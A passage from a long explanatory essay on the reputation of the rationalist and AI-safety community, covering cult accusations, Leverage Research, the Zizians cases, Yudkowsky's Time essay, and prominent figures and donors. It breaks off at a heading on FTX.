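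Some people were distressed, but there is little evidence that many were. Roko reported that one person at the Singularity Institute had been worried enough to have "terrible nightmares", and he later wished he had never learned about these ideas. Ziz LaSota, the central figure in a splinter group suspected of several killings, also wrote of coming to fear endless torture by hostile AIs. A news outlet turned the nightmares into a rumor that a reader had had a nervous breakdown, and an encyclopedia article then changed this to "some readers". Alignment Forum contributors say that the only evidence anyone has produced of widespread belief is the ban itself. They are defending their own community, but the way the story grew as it was retold supports them.

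The affair still reduced trust in Yudkowsky among people who knew the forum well. One reader wrote in 2010 that it had forced them to seriously consider whether Yudkowsky had gone crazy.

### Members worried about it too

In *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult* (2007), written before LessWrong existed, Yudkowsky argued that any group with an unusual goal, good or bad, drifts toward cultishness unless its members keep working against it. He compared this to a house in summer, which stays cool only while the air conditioning is on. He added that naming a group after reason no more prevents the drift than putting up a sign saying "Cold!" cools the house. His example was the circle around the novelist Ayn Rand, who preached rationality and ended up with devoted followers. He wanted people to ask how cultish a group is, and where, rather than whether it is a cult.

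A commenter suggested that a group devoted to rationality might still have an advantage, because it has publicly accepted a standard that critics can hold it to. Another replied that the group could redefine rationality to exclude its critics' arguments. Both points are plausible, and a group's awareness that it could become like a cult doesn't by itself prevent that.

In a related essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky warned against nervously seeking reassurance, as when people find a list of cult practices, notice that their own group doesn't deprive anyone of sleep, and relax. He compared this to reasoning, "If it doesn't have fur, it must not be a cat." In the 2010 discussion of public relations, one user nonetheless compared LessWrong with the warning signs listed by the sociologist Eileen Barker. Another thought two to four of her six signs were present, only one of them strongly.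 A third found the argument reassuring, because once one person criticized the forum, other critics joined in.

By 2012 people were searching Google for "less wrong cult" often enough for users of the LessWrong forum to notice. Some users feared that their own discussions would raise the forum's ranking in searches for "cult", so they began writing "phyg", which is "cult" with each letter moved 13 places along the alphabet. LessWrong's *Phyg*, which explains the term, says that people had wondered about the cult label partly because "there sure was a charismatic leader". The code word was a bad idea because it was meant to make the group look less like a cult but gave it a secret word for "cult". Several users said so at the time, though another mocked the idea that caring about search rankings is a sign of a cult leader.

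The discussion continued for years, and LessWrong's *Cults*, an index of posts on the subject, runs from 2007 to recent years. It includes Oliver Habryka's *My tentative best guess on how EAs and Rationalists sometimes turn crazy* (2023). Yudkowsky had described a general tendency, but Habryka was trying to explain how people he knew had gone wrong. He describes how insecure members compete to show devotion, which drives out people who don't want to meet the rising standard. Those who remain are more devoted on average, and the pressure to profess something more extreme increases.

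### Mockers, reporters and a friendlier book

RationalWiki did the most to establish the cult image. Its article *Roko's basilisk* advises readers to replace "artificial intelligence" with "God" and "acausal trade", the supposed bargaining across time, with "prayer". It also concedes that LessWrong users usually downvoted and ignored silly ideas, and that the basilisk became famous because of how Yudkowsky reacted. Other critics gathered on SneerClub, a Reddit forum for making fun of rationalists. A poster on one hostile forum summed up LessWrong's purpose as letting Yudkowsky live forever inside "the AI God". Hostile forums kept a record of embarrassing posts, which was useful to reporters, but they had no reason to record the dull ones.

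The British journalist Tom Chivers gave a much more sympathetic account in his 2019 book *The AI Does Not Hate You*. The title comes from Yudkowsky's line that an AI need not hate people to destroy them, since they are made of atoms it could use for something else. Chivers interviewed many leading figures in the community, although Yudkowsky would only answer technical questions. He asked whether they were just an unusually nerdy doomsday cult, and whether they might be right. He also discussed the community's problems. For example, he explained that misogynists and white nationalists had gathered on rationalist forums because people there would debate them politely when other sites would have thrown them out, and that this had damaged the rationalists' reputation.

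In *Book Review* (2019), Scott Aaronson praised Chivers as nearly the only outsider to judge the rationalists' ideas on a scale from true to false rather than "from quirky to offensive". Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, was friendly with the community by then, so he was not a neutral reviewer. He expected critics to say Chivers understood the rationalists too well to be detached.

### Did AI researchers judge by these customs?

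A few technical people clearly found the community cultlike. Aaronson, who worked on quantum computing rather than AI, had known Yudkowsky since about 2006 but kept his distance for years, partly because the community's "cultier aspects" repelled him. He changed his mind after rationalists defended him in an online quarrel. Progress in AI, the blogger Scott Alexander's constant self-doubt, and interesting research papers also helped persuade him.

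The closest thing to direct testimony comes from a Google scientist who worked on neural networks and roomed with the Harper's reporter at the 2013 workshop. At the closing party, the hosts had stacked copies of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story under a note reading "very addictive. very mind-altering". The scientist called the rationalists "the nicest people you'd ever meet", then asked whether effective, rational people would really be there. "Something a little weird, no?" he said. This is only one person's opinion, and he thought well enough of the community to attend.

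Other complaints that mention cults are about different issues. Someone who had worked on language models wrote on effective altruism's forum that friends' behavior reminded them of Scientology, because the friends made predictions nobody could disprove and published too little in journals. The writer didn't mention group houses, rituals or the basilisk.

Most of these customs also came too late to explain the earliest dismissals. AAAI's panel met in February 2009, the month LessWrong opened. That same year, Horvitz compared talk of superhuman machines to the Rapture, before the Harry Potter story, the basilisk or the first Solstice. In 2010, a LessWrong user doubted that anyone at that year's Singularity Summit had heard about the deleted post unless they regularly read the forum. The customs probably made an existing reputation last longer, mostly among journalists and people who spent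 a lot of time online.

They have not kept all AI researchers away. According to Religion News Service, the guest list for the December 2025 Solstice included many researchers from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other AI organizations.

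## Does the word "cult" fit?

The word "cult" fits a few small groups in and around the rationalist community fairly well, but it fits the wider community poorly and AI-safety researchers as a whole hardly at all. Much of the evidence consists of former members' recollections, press reports and criminal charges that no jury has decided.

### What scholars mean by it

In the 1950s the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed people who had gone through "thought reform" in Communist China. His 1961 book describes settings in which the authorities control what people hear and say, make them confess their faults, and teach them stock phrases that discourage further thought. Lifton later listed three marks of a cult: a charismatic leader whom members increasingly worship, coercive persuasion of the kind he had studied, and sexual, financial or other exploitation of members by those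 at the top.

The sociologist Janja Lalich once belonged to a radical Marxist party. In *Bounded Choice* (2004), she compared it with Heaven's Gate, a group whose members killed themselves in 1997 because they expected to board a spacecraft. Lalich thinks people in such groups still make choices, but their beliefs, the group's rules and pressure from friends leave them few options they can take seriously. An act that looks insane to outsiders can then seem to members like the only decent thing to do.

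Other scholars want to drop the word. James Richardson, also a sociologist, argued in 1993 that popular use had made "cult" a term of abuse, and many of his colleagues now write "new religious movement". The word has also done damage. In the 1970s and 1980s, some American parents hired "deprogrammers" to abduct their adult children from unpopular religions, on the theory that a brainwashed person had never really chosen to join. Eileen Barker, whose warning signs a LessWrong user later applied to the forum, tested that theory by studying the Unification Church, often known as the Moonies. She found that about nine in ten people who attended its London-area workshops did not join, and most of those who joined left within a few years.

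This is a good reason to distrust the label, but some groups do hurt their members, whatever anyone calls them. It helps to ask about particular practices instead:

- a leader whom members cannot criticize
- control of daily life, including sleep, housing, money and work
- isolation from people outside the group
- punishment of members who disagree
- a high cost of leaving

This list omits strange beliefs and rituals because plenty of harmless groups have them. Each item is a matter of degree. On his podcast Clearer Thinking, Spencer Greenberg guessed that people start calling a group "cult-y" when it has three or four of the traits they associate with cults, and that they don't clearly distinguish it from a group that has them all.

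### Leverage Research and Black Lotus

Leverage Research was an independent organization in the San Francisco Bay Area, led by Geoff Anders, that studied psychology as part of a plan to save the world. Zoe Curzi, a former member, published an account of it in 2021. Jessica Taylor's *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) quotes her at length. According to Curzi, the plan relied on "highly moldable young people" turning themselves into Elon Musks. A supervisor told her there was good reason to think Anders was the best philosopher who had ever lived. Trainers did intimate psychological work, called debugging, on people they also lived with or whose funding they decided. Junior people never debugged their superiors. People who left signed an unofficial agreement not to speak badly of the organization. Curzi wrote that it took her years to trust her own judgment again.

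Ozy Brennan, a member of the rationalist community, interviewed ten people connected with Leverage and similar groups for Asterisk in 2025. Leverage's researchers had a theory of how beliefs and goals fit together, and practiced "belief reporting", in which people resolved to tell the truth and then said what they "really" believed. Someone briefly irritated with a partner might report not loving them and end the relationship. The researchers later came to think that mental processes could pass from one person to another through tiny facial expressions. They called these processes "demons", at first as a metaphor. Eventually people had to work around colleagues' beliefs in demons and magic even to decide who would pick up the groceries, and factions fought each other with occult rituals.

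Brennan's interviewees did not blame any one person. They described a trainer who broke people down in six-hour sessions while losing sleep to panic attacks that her own sessions had caused. Other parts of Leverage, such as a team that developed a cryptocurrency, stayed fairly normal. Olli Payne, who worked for its sister organization Paradigm in 2019 and 2020, found the tools taught at a workshop "incredibly useful". Anders eventually broke up the original organization, and one former member credited him with stopping the harm.

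Black Lotus, a camp at the annual Burning Man festival in the Nevada desert, had a more obvious leader, Brent Dill. Brennan calls Dill an "alleged rapist" and reports that he had a lot of control over members. When a follower objected to his behavior, Dill approached several others about talking to the objector. If three of them thought Dill was in the wrong and one agreed with him, he sent the one who agreed. Dill also persuaded some people that he was a genius who would do fantastic things once he stopped being depressed, and that no sacrifice for his recovery was too great. Even so, one member was grateful to the camp. He had been stuck in a dead-end job until Dill put him in charge of a construction team of a dozen people, and he found he was good at it.

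### Complaints about MIRI and CFAR

Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. She wrote that most of what people considered bad about Leverage had also happened around MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which taught reasoning skills.

By her account, research at MIRI became very secretive as its leaders came to expect human-level AI sooner. She and her colleagues were told not even to ask each other what they were working on. People discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when AI would arrive, because they thought discussing timelines might speed its arrival. When she doubted that AI was close, someone in the community told her she must think she was better at "meta-rationality" than Yudkowsky. She also recalled Anna Salamon, then head of CFAR, worrying that a critic was making a MIRI employee "downvote Eliezer in his head", which would leave the community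 without an agreed leader. Salamon said years later that she had been concerned about bias.

In October 2017 Taylor had a psychotic break and spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital. She believed that she was evil and had destroyed parts of the world with demonic powers. She wrote that this was hardly surprising after a year in which people had encouraged her to think that a blog post could destroy the world. At least three other people in the same social circle needed psychiatric hospitalization.

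Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who used to write Slate Star Codex, replied that most and perhaps all of these people had been involved with one of two dissident circles, the Zizians or a group around Michael Vassar, the Singularity Institute's former president. Both circles regarded MIRI and CFAR as corrupt, and Alexander thought the main connection to the two organizations was that Vassar's circle recruited from their social network. He admitted that he had no hard evidence for all of this.

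Others disputed the comparison with Leverage. One person guessed that a random American would be at least ten times more horrified by life on Leverage's psychology team in its worst period than by working at MIRI or CFAR. A former CFAR employee said their friendships outside the community grew stronger while they worked there. But someone responding from MIRI's side accepted that Taylor was reporting her memories truthfully.

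Taylor's account is good evidence that MIRI could be a bad place for a vulnerable person to work. It is weaker evidence that MIRI caused the breakdowns, since nobody knows how many to expect among young people like these, some of whom, including Taylor, had used psychedelic drugs. Taylor did not think "cult" was the right complaint. She thought that ordinary companies often damage their employees too, and that the details matter more than the label. She did not regret choosing MIRI over Google.

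### Reports of sexual misconduct

In February 2023 TIME published accounts from seven women connected with effective altruism, who described misconduct ranging from harassment to sexual assault. In March Ellen Huet of Bloomberg reported allegations of sexual misconduct, and mental breakdowns like Taylor's, among rationalists and AI-safety researchers in the Bay Area. These are mostly allegations, many of them anonymous, not court findings. But a trustee of Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several of the movement's main organizations, identified himself as the man in one of TIME's accounts, apologized and resigned from the board.

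Lifton considered sexual exploitation by a leader a mark of a cult, but the women described different men in a loose network. Similar reports have come out of universities and the film industry. The women's circumstances were more like those in a cult, because a woman whose employer, landlord and friends all belong to the same circle risks a great deal by complaining about one of its members.

### The Zizians

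The Zizians are a small group of vegan anarchists who broke away from the rationalist community. They are named after Ziz LaSota, a computer engineering graduate from Alaska who moved to the Bay Area hoping to join the effective altruists and rationalists. LaSota taught that the two halves of a person's brain can have different genders and conflicting values. According to Brennan, the group also followed an obscure version of decision theory in which a person should always escalate when threatened.

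CFAR stopped inviting LaSota to events after several of its staff raised concerns. In 2019 LaSota and three others protested outside a CFAR event in masks, handing out pamphlets against CFAR and MIRI. Police arrested them, mistakenly believing they were armed. An anonymous rationalist then published a warning, calling the group a cult and naming it the Zizians. The community had therefore shut the group out about three years before the first killing.

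Six people have died in incidents linked to the group, and as of late 2026 no court has convicted anyone of killing them.

The first death was in November 2022 in Vallejo, California, where several members lived in converted trucks on land owned by Curtis Lind and faced eviction. Lind said a group attacked him, stabbing him repeatedly and running a sword through him. He shot and killed one of them, Emma Borhanian. Prosecutors charged two others, Dao and Leatham, with attempted murder and with murdering Borhanian, on the theory that they were responsible for her death, according to Courthouse News (2025). Their trial is due to start in January 2027.

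On New Year's Eve 2022, Richard and Rita Zajko were shot dead in their Pennsylvania home. In June 2026 prosecutors charged their daughter Michelle, an associate of LaSota, with murder, burglary and conspiracy, and said she had not acted alone. ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026) reports that she denies any involvement and has suggested that her father may have killed her mother and then himself.

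Lind survived the first attack and was going to testify about it, but in January 2025 someone stabbed him to death outside his property. Prosecutors accuse Maximilian Snyder, a 22-year-old computer scientist, of lying in wait and killing Lind to silence him, a charge that can carry the death penalty, according to Open Vallejo's *Man accused of killing witness in Vallejo could face death penalty* (2025). Snyder pleaded not guilty, according to Lacy's *A Zizian follower pleads not guilty to murdering Vallejo landlord*. From jail, he dictated a long letter to Yudkowsky, saying he used to be his follower. Yudkowsky refused to read it and said that an audience "should not be a reward for crime".

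Three days after Lind's death, Border Patrol agents stopped a car in Vermont. Agent David Maland and Ophelia Bauckholt, one of the two people in the car, died in the shootout that followed. Prosecutors charged the other, Teresa Youngblut, with murdering Maland and are seeking the death penalty. Youngblut has pleaded not guilty. The defense says there are reasons to doubt the officers' accounts of the shooting (Keays, 2026, *‘Substantial concerns’*). By July 2026, the defense had also been waiting 18 months for prosecutors to share their evidence, according to *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence* (Vermont Business Magazine, 2026).

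Police arrested LaSota in Maryland in February 2025. She faces state charges of trespassing and illegal gun and drug possession, and a federal charge of having guns while a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged her with any of the killings. In November 2026 the news site The Banner reported that she would represent herself in the federal case (Fenton, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*). Her lawyers had earlier said she rejects the word "Zizian" and denies that she and her friends formed a cult.

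Some reporters have gone further than the courts. While the accused were still awaiting trial, Courthouse News wrote of killings that LaSota's "followers have carried out."

### Why such groups arose

Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small rationalist groups with very strange beliefs, some of them harmless. The explanation in Asterisk begins with the people who join. Readers of the Sequences may expect that a better way of thinking will solve all their problems and put them among the few who shape humanity's future. This promise appeals most to people in serious trouble. Many members of the worst groups were mentally ill, unemployed or barely able to pay for somewhere to sleep, and many were transgender and had been cut off by their families. They hoped an authority would fix their minds and give them a part in saving the world.

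Rationalists also admire two habits that are risky in combination. "Taking ideas seriously" means acting on everything a belief implies, and "agency" means pursuing a goal even when that requires breaking rules. A bad theory of psychology is fairly harmless in a seminar but can do a lot of damage when ten housemates use it to decide how to treat each other. Fear of AI makes this worse, because people who think humanity will soon die, and that their own depression is keeping them from helping, may try almost anything to fix themselves. Distrust of experts doesn't protect them either. Taylor told Brennan that some rationalists "do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities".

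Brennan's most useful observation is that people in the bad groups talked for hours about psychology and each other. One interviewee remembered ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip signaled an intention to let down one's comrades. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined Benton House, the first rationalist group house, and he believed that the whole future depended on his getting out of bed to learn programming. He learned, and now works as a programmer. CFAR, which also developed psychological techniques, mostly tested them on outside volunteers for about an hour each and dropped those that didn't seem to help.

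The same pattern appeared inside Leverage, where teams with practical projects did better than teams that spent their days debugging each other. This is fairly good evidence because those teams shared a leader and a theory, though steadier people may have chosen the practical work. One interviewee suspected rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, only "more interestingly dysfunctional", but Brennan did not compare them with other subcultures.

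Brennan also disagrees with the many academics who think a group's beliefs matter less than threats, lost sleep and isolation. Most interviewees blamed the beliefs themselves for the damage. Brennan's best example is Snyder, who seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog. If he is guilty, he became violent without anyone controlling his daily life. However, Brennan admits that any account of the Zizians' inner workings is speculative.

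### The small groups

Black Lotus comes closest to having a leader beyond criticism, since Dill arranged for someone who agreed with him to answer every objection. At Leverage, at least one supervisor revered Anders, but the worst pressure often came from colleagues. Police and prosecutors treat LaSota as the Zizians' leader, but members say they have no leader.

Leverage had the most control over daily life. It provided its researchers' meals and transportation, handled their mail, and was also the source of their work, therapy, friends and partners. This may have begun as kindness, but some people were helpless when they left. The Zizians lived together on boats and then in trucks, and experimented with a technique meant to let half the brain sleep at a time, which probably made it harder for them to think clearly.

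All three groups were isolated. Leverage's teams kept their research secret even from each other, so the healthier ones could not check the others. Several people told Brennan that the main sign that someone had become a Zizian was that they vanished from the internet for months.

Dissenters at Black Lotus had to deal with Dill's chosen messenger, and Curzi feared how people would react if she spoke about Leverage. There is little evidence on how the Zizians treated dissent, because hardly anyone who knows will talk. Brennan thinks the group has no former members, but one of the four people arrested at the 2019 protest reports breaking contact in 2022.

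On this evidence, "cult" is a fair word for Black Lotus and for the worst parts of Leverage. It probably fits the Zizians too, although the evidence of isolation is much stronger than the evidence that LaSota controlled anyone. MIRI and CFAR around 2017 had some of the same features in a milder form, mainly secrecy and heavy pressure to agree about AI. But they did not control their employees' lives, and Taylor was able to leave and criticize them publicly.

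### The wider community

Many rationalists revere Yudkowsky, and if Taylor remembers Salamon's remark correctly, at least one organizer thought the community needed him as its leader. But members do criticize him. Hanson debated him on the blog where they both wrote, and Karnofsky published his critique of the Singularity Institute on LessWrong, where the institute's director conceded much of it.

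Nobody tells ordinary members where to live or how to spend their money, and many know the community only as a website. Isolation is a greater risk in Berkeley, where people can end up working, living and dating within the same circle without anyone planning it. Taylor drifted away from old friends and family, who did not understand why her work mattered so much.

The reaction to Taylor's post is a good test of how the community treats dissent. In a follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), she reported that the post's score was above 200 until Alexander replied, then fell to 61 while his comment rose to 382. Readers may have been deferring to a famous member, or he may have told them something important that she had left out. Either way, the argument took place in public, and anyone can still read the criticism. But she had been afraid to write it for years, and people from unpopular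 groups such as Leverage had to defend their work at parties.

Leaving is easy for someone who only reads the forum but much harder for someone whose job, home and partner all came from the community. Easy exit is also weaker evidence against the word "cult" than it seems, because Barker found that most converts left the Moonies too.

Greg Epstein thinks the whole movement comes close to being a cult. He is the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT and wrote *Tech Agnostic*, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Greg M. Epstein*. In remarks to The New York Times, quoted in SFist's *NYT Gives Some Slightly Better PR to Berkeley Rationalist Group* (2025), he spoke of the billions of dollars at stake and the lives that this group's "eccentric vision" is changing around the world. He said it would not have to be much more "cult-y" to count as a cult.

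Money and influence are good reasons to examine a movement closely, but they are weak evidence of how it treats its members. A cult can be poor and obscure, as the Zizians were. Epstein also applies the comparison with religion very broadly. In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, he finds digital gods, moral codes and threats of damnation across the tech world, and the subtitle of his book calls technology the world's most powerful religion. If he is right, AI-risk advocates do resemble a religion, but so do the people who build AI without worrying about it.

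The sociologist Colin Campbell's term "cultic milieu" fits better. In 1972 he used it to describe a loose, lasting world of people interested in rejected ideas, from which new cults keep forming. The cults themselves are usually small and short-lived. Brennan has applied the term to the rationalists, describing them as people who distrust authority, want to work things out for themselves and like knowing what others don't. Such people are attracted to rejected ideas whether or not the ideas are correct. The journalist Max Read similarly calls rationalism a "breeding ground" for groups that are cult-like at best, though he notes that it doesn't necessarily lead anyone to violence.

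### AI-safety researchers

AI-safety researchers as a whole meet almost none of the criteria. They have no common leader, and many work for companies that compete with each other. SFist lists Shane Legg, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano among the people the rationalists have counted as their own. Legg co-founded DeepMind, Amodei runs Anthropic, and Christiano used to work at OpenAI. Yudkowsky evidently doesn't direct them, since he wants nobody to build the systems that all three companies are racing to build.

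These researchers may still influence each other too much, since many read the same forums and share friends. But someone who stops believing in the cause can usually find other work in machine learning, sometimes for more money. Taylor took a pay cut when she chose MIRI over Google.

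## How did public figures and donors shape the reputation?

Most people learned about AI risk from a few celebrities or from news about the field's wealthy donors. These figures brought the cause attention and embarrassment, Yudkowsky most of all. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) observed that the AI safety community has no single text for critics to answer, but "it does have a central figure". The three run a startup that aims to automate all work, and their critics say it will help destroy the world. They replied by arguing against Yudkowsky's latest book. That is a fair way to answer Yudkowsky, but many people in AI safety are far less certain of disaster than he is.

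### Yudkowsky in public

Yudkowsky left school after eighth grade because of chronic health problems and taught himself computer science. DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprint of a 2025 New York Times profile, quotes Ben Goertzel, who met the teenage Yudkowsky and got the impression that he thought nobody else alive was clever enough to build AGI. When Yudkowsky first met the profile's reporter, he told him there was a 99.5% chance that AI would kill him. When the reporter later asked whether progress in understanding the inner workings of AI models had changed his mind, Yudkowsky said it was like asking a physicist whether recent discoveries had changed his view of rocks falling off cliffs.

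He had sounded even bleaker on April 1, 2022, when he announced that MIRI's new strategy was to help people face extinction with dignity. Some readers took it for an April Fools' joke, but Lawfare quotes him calling survival "unattainable" and notes that his pessimism has not changed since. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, puts the odds of doom "above 95 percent", according to Arc.

It is hard to get such numbers from the four-step argument. Someone who is 90% sure of each step, given the ones before it, should be about 66% sure of the conclusion (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Being 99.5% sure of the conclusion requires nearly 99.9% confidence in every step. Yudkowsky rejects this kind of calculation because he thinks disaster can come about in many ways, so blocking one of them doesn't help much. He had supplied one of the most famous probabilities of doom himself, but by 2025 he was tired of people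 trading them and told them to "stop making up these numbers".

Before his book came out, Yudkowsky trimmed his beard, replaced his golden top hat with a newsboy cap and, at a fan's suggestion, took an erotic fantasy novel off Amazon. Watkins (2025) still calls him "not a serious person" in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, a New Statesman review that dwells on his fan fiction. Watkins questions Yudkowsky's standing but doesn't rebut the claim that AI will one day kill everyone, and admits that he can't say whether it will.

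### The *Time* essay

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky (2023), in *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, an essay for *Time*, said that this was better than nothing but that he had not signed, because the letter asked for too little. He proposed much more:

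- an indefinite, worldwide ban on large new training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries
- the shutdown of all large clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI
- a limit on the computing power anyone may use for training, which would fall as training methods improved
- international agreements to stop the work from moving elsewhere, and tracking of every GPU sold
- willingness to destroy a "rogue datacenter" by airstrike if a country outside the agreement was building one
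- willingness among allied nuclear powers to run "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs

He added that diplomats should openly rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange.

The essay did not propose using nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky explained on Twitter that he was talking about the risk that the other country would retaliate. But many readers understood him more crudely. Vice ran the headline "AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI", and objected that he wanted people to fear a hypothetical danger more than the nuclear war his measures might cause. This criticism is harsh but close to the text, since he did rank advanced AI as the worse danger. Pirate Wires' *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)* described him as preferring a higher risk of nuclear war to the release of OpenAI's latest chatbot,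 although his argument was about much more powerful systems that nobody had built yet. Two years later, Watkins was still referring to "nuclear strikes on data centres".

Other critics called the essay an incitement to violence. Yudkowsky replied that every law ultimately depends on force. He said he wanted governments to act openly under a treaty and did not endorse attacks by individuals. He conceded that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, so bombing a country that hadn't signed would be extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

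Whether the plan is reasonable depends mostly on how likely disaster is without it. Suppose enforcing the ban adds a 5% chance of a nuclear war that would kill half of humanity, an expected loss of 2.5% of everyone alive. Someone who is 99% sure that AI will otherwise kill everybody should accept that risk immediately. Someone who puts the chance at 1% should reject it even if the ban works perfectly, if we leave out future generations. At 10%, the answer depends on how likely the ban is to work. If it has a one in five chance of preventing the disaster, it saves an expected 2% of people, which is less than the 2.5% expected loss from war.

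Yudkowsky's essay got attention that years of careful papers had not. Within days, a reporter raised it at a White House press briefing. Some of his allies feared that he had alienated people sympathetic to AI safety who still wanted to use AI. Others thought ordinary people would find "maybe don't build it" more sensible than the industry did. One of them showed the essay to four friends outside the movement. One friend thought it made sense to slow AI development drastically, and another wanted safeguards but found the writing overwrought.

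### Altman's tribute

In the same year, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tweeted that he thought Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI. He said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI and had been "critical in the decision to start OpenAI", and suggested that he might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. The compliment was barbed, because Yudkowsky wanted to stop AGI. It also suited Altman, who could present OpenAI as a result of the work of one of its fiercest critics.

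In 2010 Shane Legg took his DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis to the Singularity Summit to look for money. According to a review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Peter Thiel. Thiel became DeepMind's first major investor, and Google bought the company in 2014. DeepMind might have found another backer, but few investors were interested in AGI then.

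Thiel liked the idea partly because hardly anyone else did. By late 2012, according to another review of the biography, he had stopped investing because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. Few AI researchers would have called DeepMind mainstream. Altman recalled in an interview quoted by Fortune (2025) that in 2014 people "were afraid to talk to me" because he wanted to start an AGI project.

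Yudkowsky's influence on OpenAI continued after its founding. A Georgetown University computer science professor reports, in an essay first published in The New York Times, that OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman led a weekly reading group on Yudkowsky's work (Ara, 2026). The professor argues that this background explains why AI executives talk about their own products as if they were forces of nature. He notes that Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, has few ties to rationalism and finds such talk useless. But Huang has his own reasons to be calm, since he sells the chips. Hinton and Russell have also warned of catastrophe, though neither came from Yudkowsky's circle.

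Some established scientists came to respect Yudkowsky's foresight more than his manner. In a blog post about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Aaronson wrote that since he had "failed to see as far ahead as they did", the least he could do was change his mind. He still planned to debate Soares about one of the book's main premises.

### Kurzweil, Musk and Bostrom

Ray Kurzweil made the subject famous but gave many people the wrong idea of what the advocates were saying. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted human-level AI by 2029 and a Singularity in 2045, in which people would merge with machines and could live indefinitely. The book also discusses dangers, but most readers remembered the dates and the immortality. Yudkowsky's institute, by contrast, was warning that the same event could kill everyone.

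It was easy to confuse Yudkowsky with Kurzweil. Yudkowsky's organization was called the Singularity Institute, and Kurzweil spoke at its Summits and served for a time on its board. When Horvitz and Selman attributed fears about AI to futurists in 2009, they named Kurzweil, who was mostly an optimist. The institute eventually sold its name and the Summit to Singularity University, which Kurzweil had co-founded. Much of the advocates' later reputation for promising eternal life came from Kurzweil, though Yudkowsky's own early enthusiasm gave it some basis.

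Elon Musk had a much larger audience than the early AI-risk advocates. In October 2014, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he called AI probably humanity's biggest existential threat and said, "With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon." He compared AI's developers to the man in horror stories who is sure he can control the demon with a pentagram and holy water. Norbert Wiener had made a similar point using a checkers program and a bottle factory, but researchers found a demon much easier to laugh at. Four months later, Andrew Ng compared the worry to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

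Musk also funded research. In January 2015 he pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which gave grants to university scientists, including Russell, and to people in the advocates' circle. For many academics, this was the first funding they had been offered for such work. Musk co-founded OpenAI that December and started his own AI company, xAI, in 2023. Skeptics reasonably asked why a man so afraid of AI kept founding companies to build it. He could answer that others would build it anyway and that he trusted himself more, though nearly every lab gives that answer.

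In January 2023, Nick Bostrom became the subject of a scandal unrelated to AI when he published an apology for an email he had sent to the extropians mailing list as a student in the mid-1990s. He apologized because he had heard that someone was about to publicize the email, in which he asserted that Black people are less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. In the apology, he called the email disgusting and repudiated it. Many critics found this inadequate because he left the question of whether groups differ genetically in intelligence to other experts instead of rejecting the idea. Oxford investigated and told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere.

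The email damaged the reputation of other AI-risk advocates as well as Bostrom's. Critics could treat it as evidence about the whole group because his book *Superintelligence* had made the argument respectable and many of the first advocates had met on the mailing list. Watkins calls the rationalists "an often racist cult", and Duncan's essay also accuses them of sympathy for race science. A group's tolerance for racism is a serious matter and can drive away people who would otherwise have joined the research, but it has no bearing on whether a superintelligent machine could be controlled.

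Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute closed on April 16, 2024 (Ough 2025, *The Misfit Prodigy*). Its relations with Oxford had soured by 2020, when the university's philosophy faculty froze its hiring and fundraising, more than two years before the scandal over Bostrom's email. The email can't have helped, but there is no good evidence that it was the main cause of the closure.

### The donors

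Five rich men account for much of the best-known money. The sums below are only the clearest examples, and they mix gifts with investments.

| Donor | Source of wealth | Examples of money given or invested |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Thiel | PayPal, Facebook shares | More than $1 million to the Singularity Institute; early investment in DeepMind |
| Jaan Tallinn | Skype | Led the $124 million funding round that started Anthropic in 2021 |
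| Elon Musk | PayPal, Tesla, SpaceX | $10 million pledged for AI-safety research in 2015 |
| Dustin Moskovitz | Facebook | Through his foundation, $30 million to OpenAI from 2017 and more than $205 million for AI work since January 2024 |
| Sam Bankman-Fried | FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange | About $160 million in promised grants for several causes in 2022; $500 million invested in Anthropic |

Thiel has since turned against the people he helped. In a September 2025 lecture, Gizmodo reported from a recording, he said that the modern Antichrist would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta [Thunberg, the climate campaigner] or Eliezer [Yudkowsky]". Critics still hold Thiel's donations against Yudkowsky, even though Thiel now compares him to the Antichrist.

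Tallinn and Moskovitz kept giving. Tallinn helped found research centers on existential risk, including the Future of Life Institute, and Moskovitz gave mainly through Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Both also invested early in Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. When groups they fund ask for rules on AI, opponents say the rules would favor Anthropic over its rivals. The donors may be sincere, but their investments create a real conflict of interest that opponents can cite.

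### The collapse of FTX

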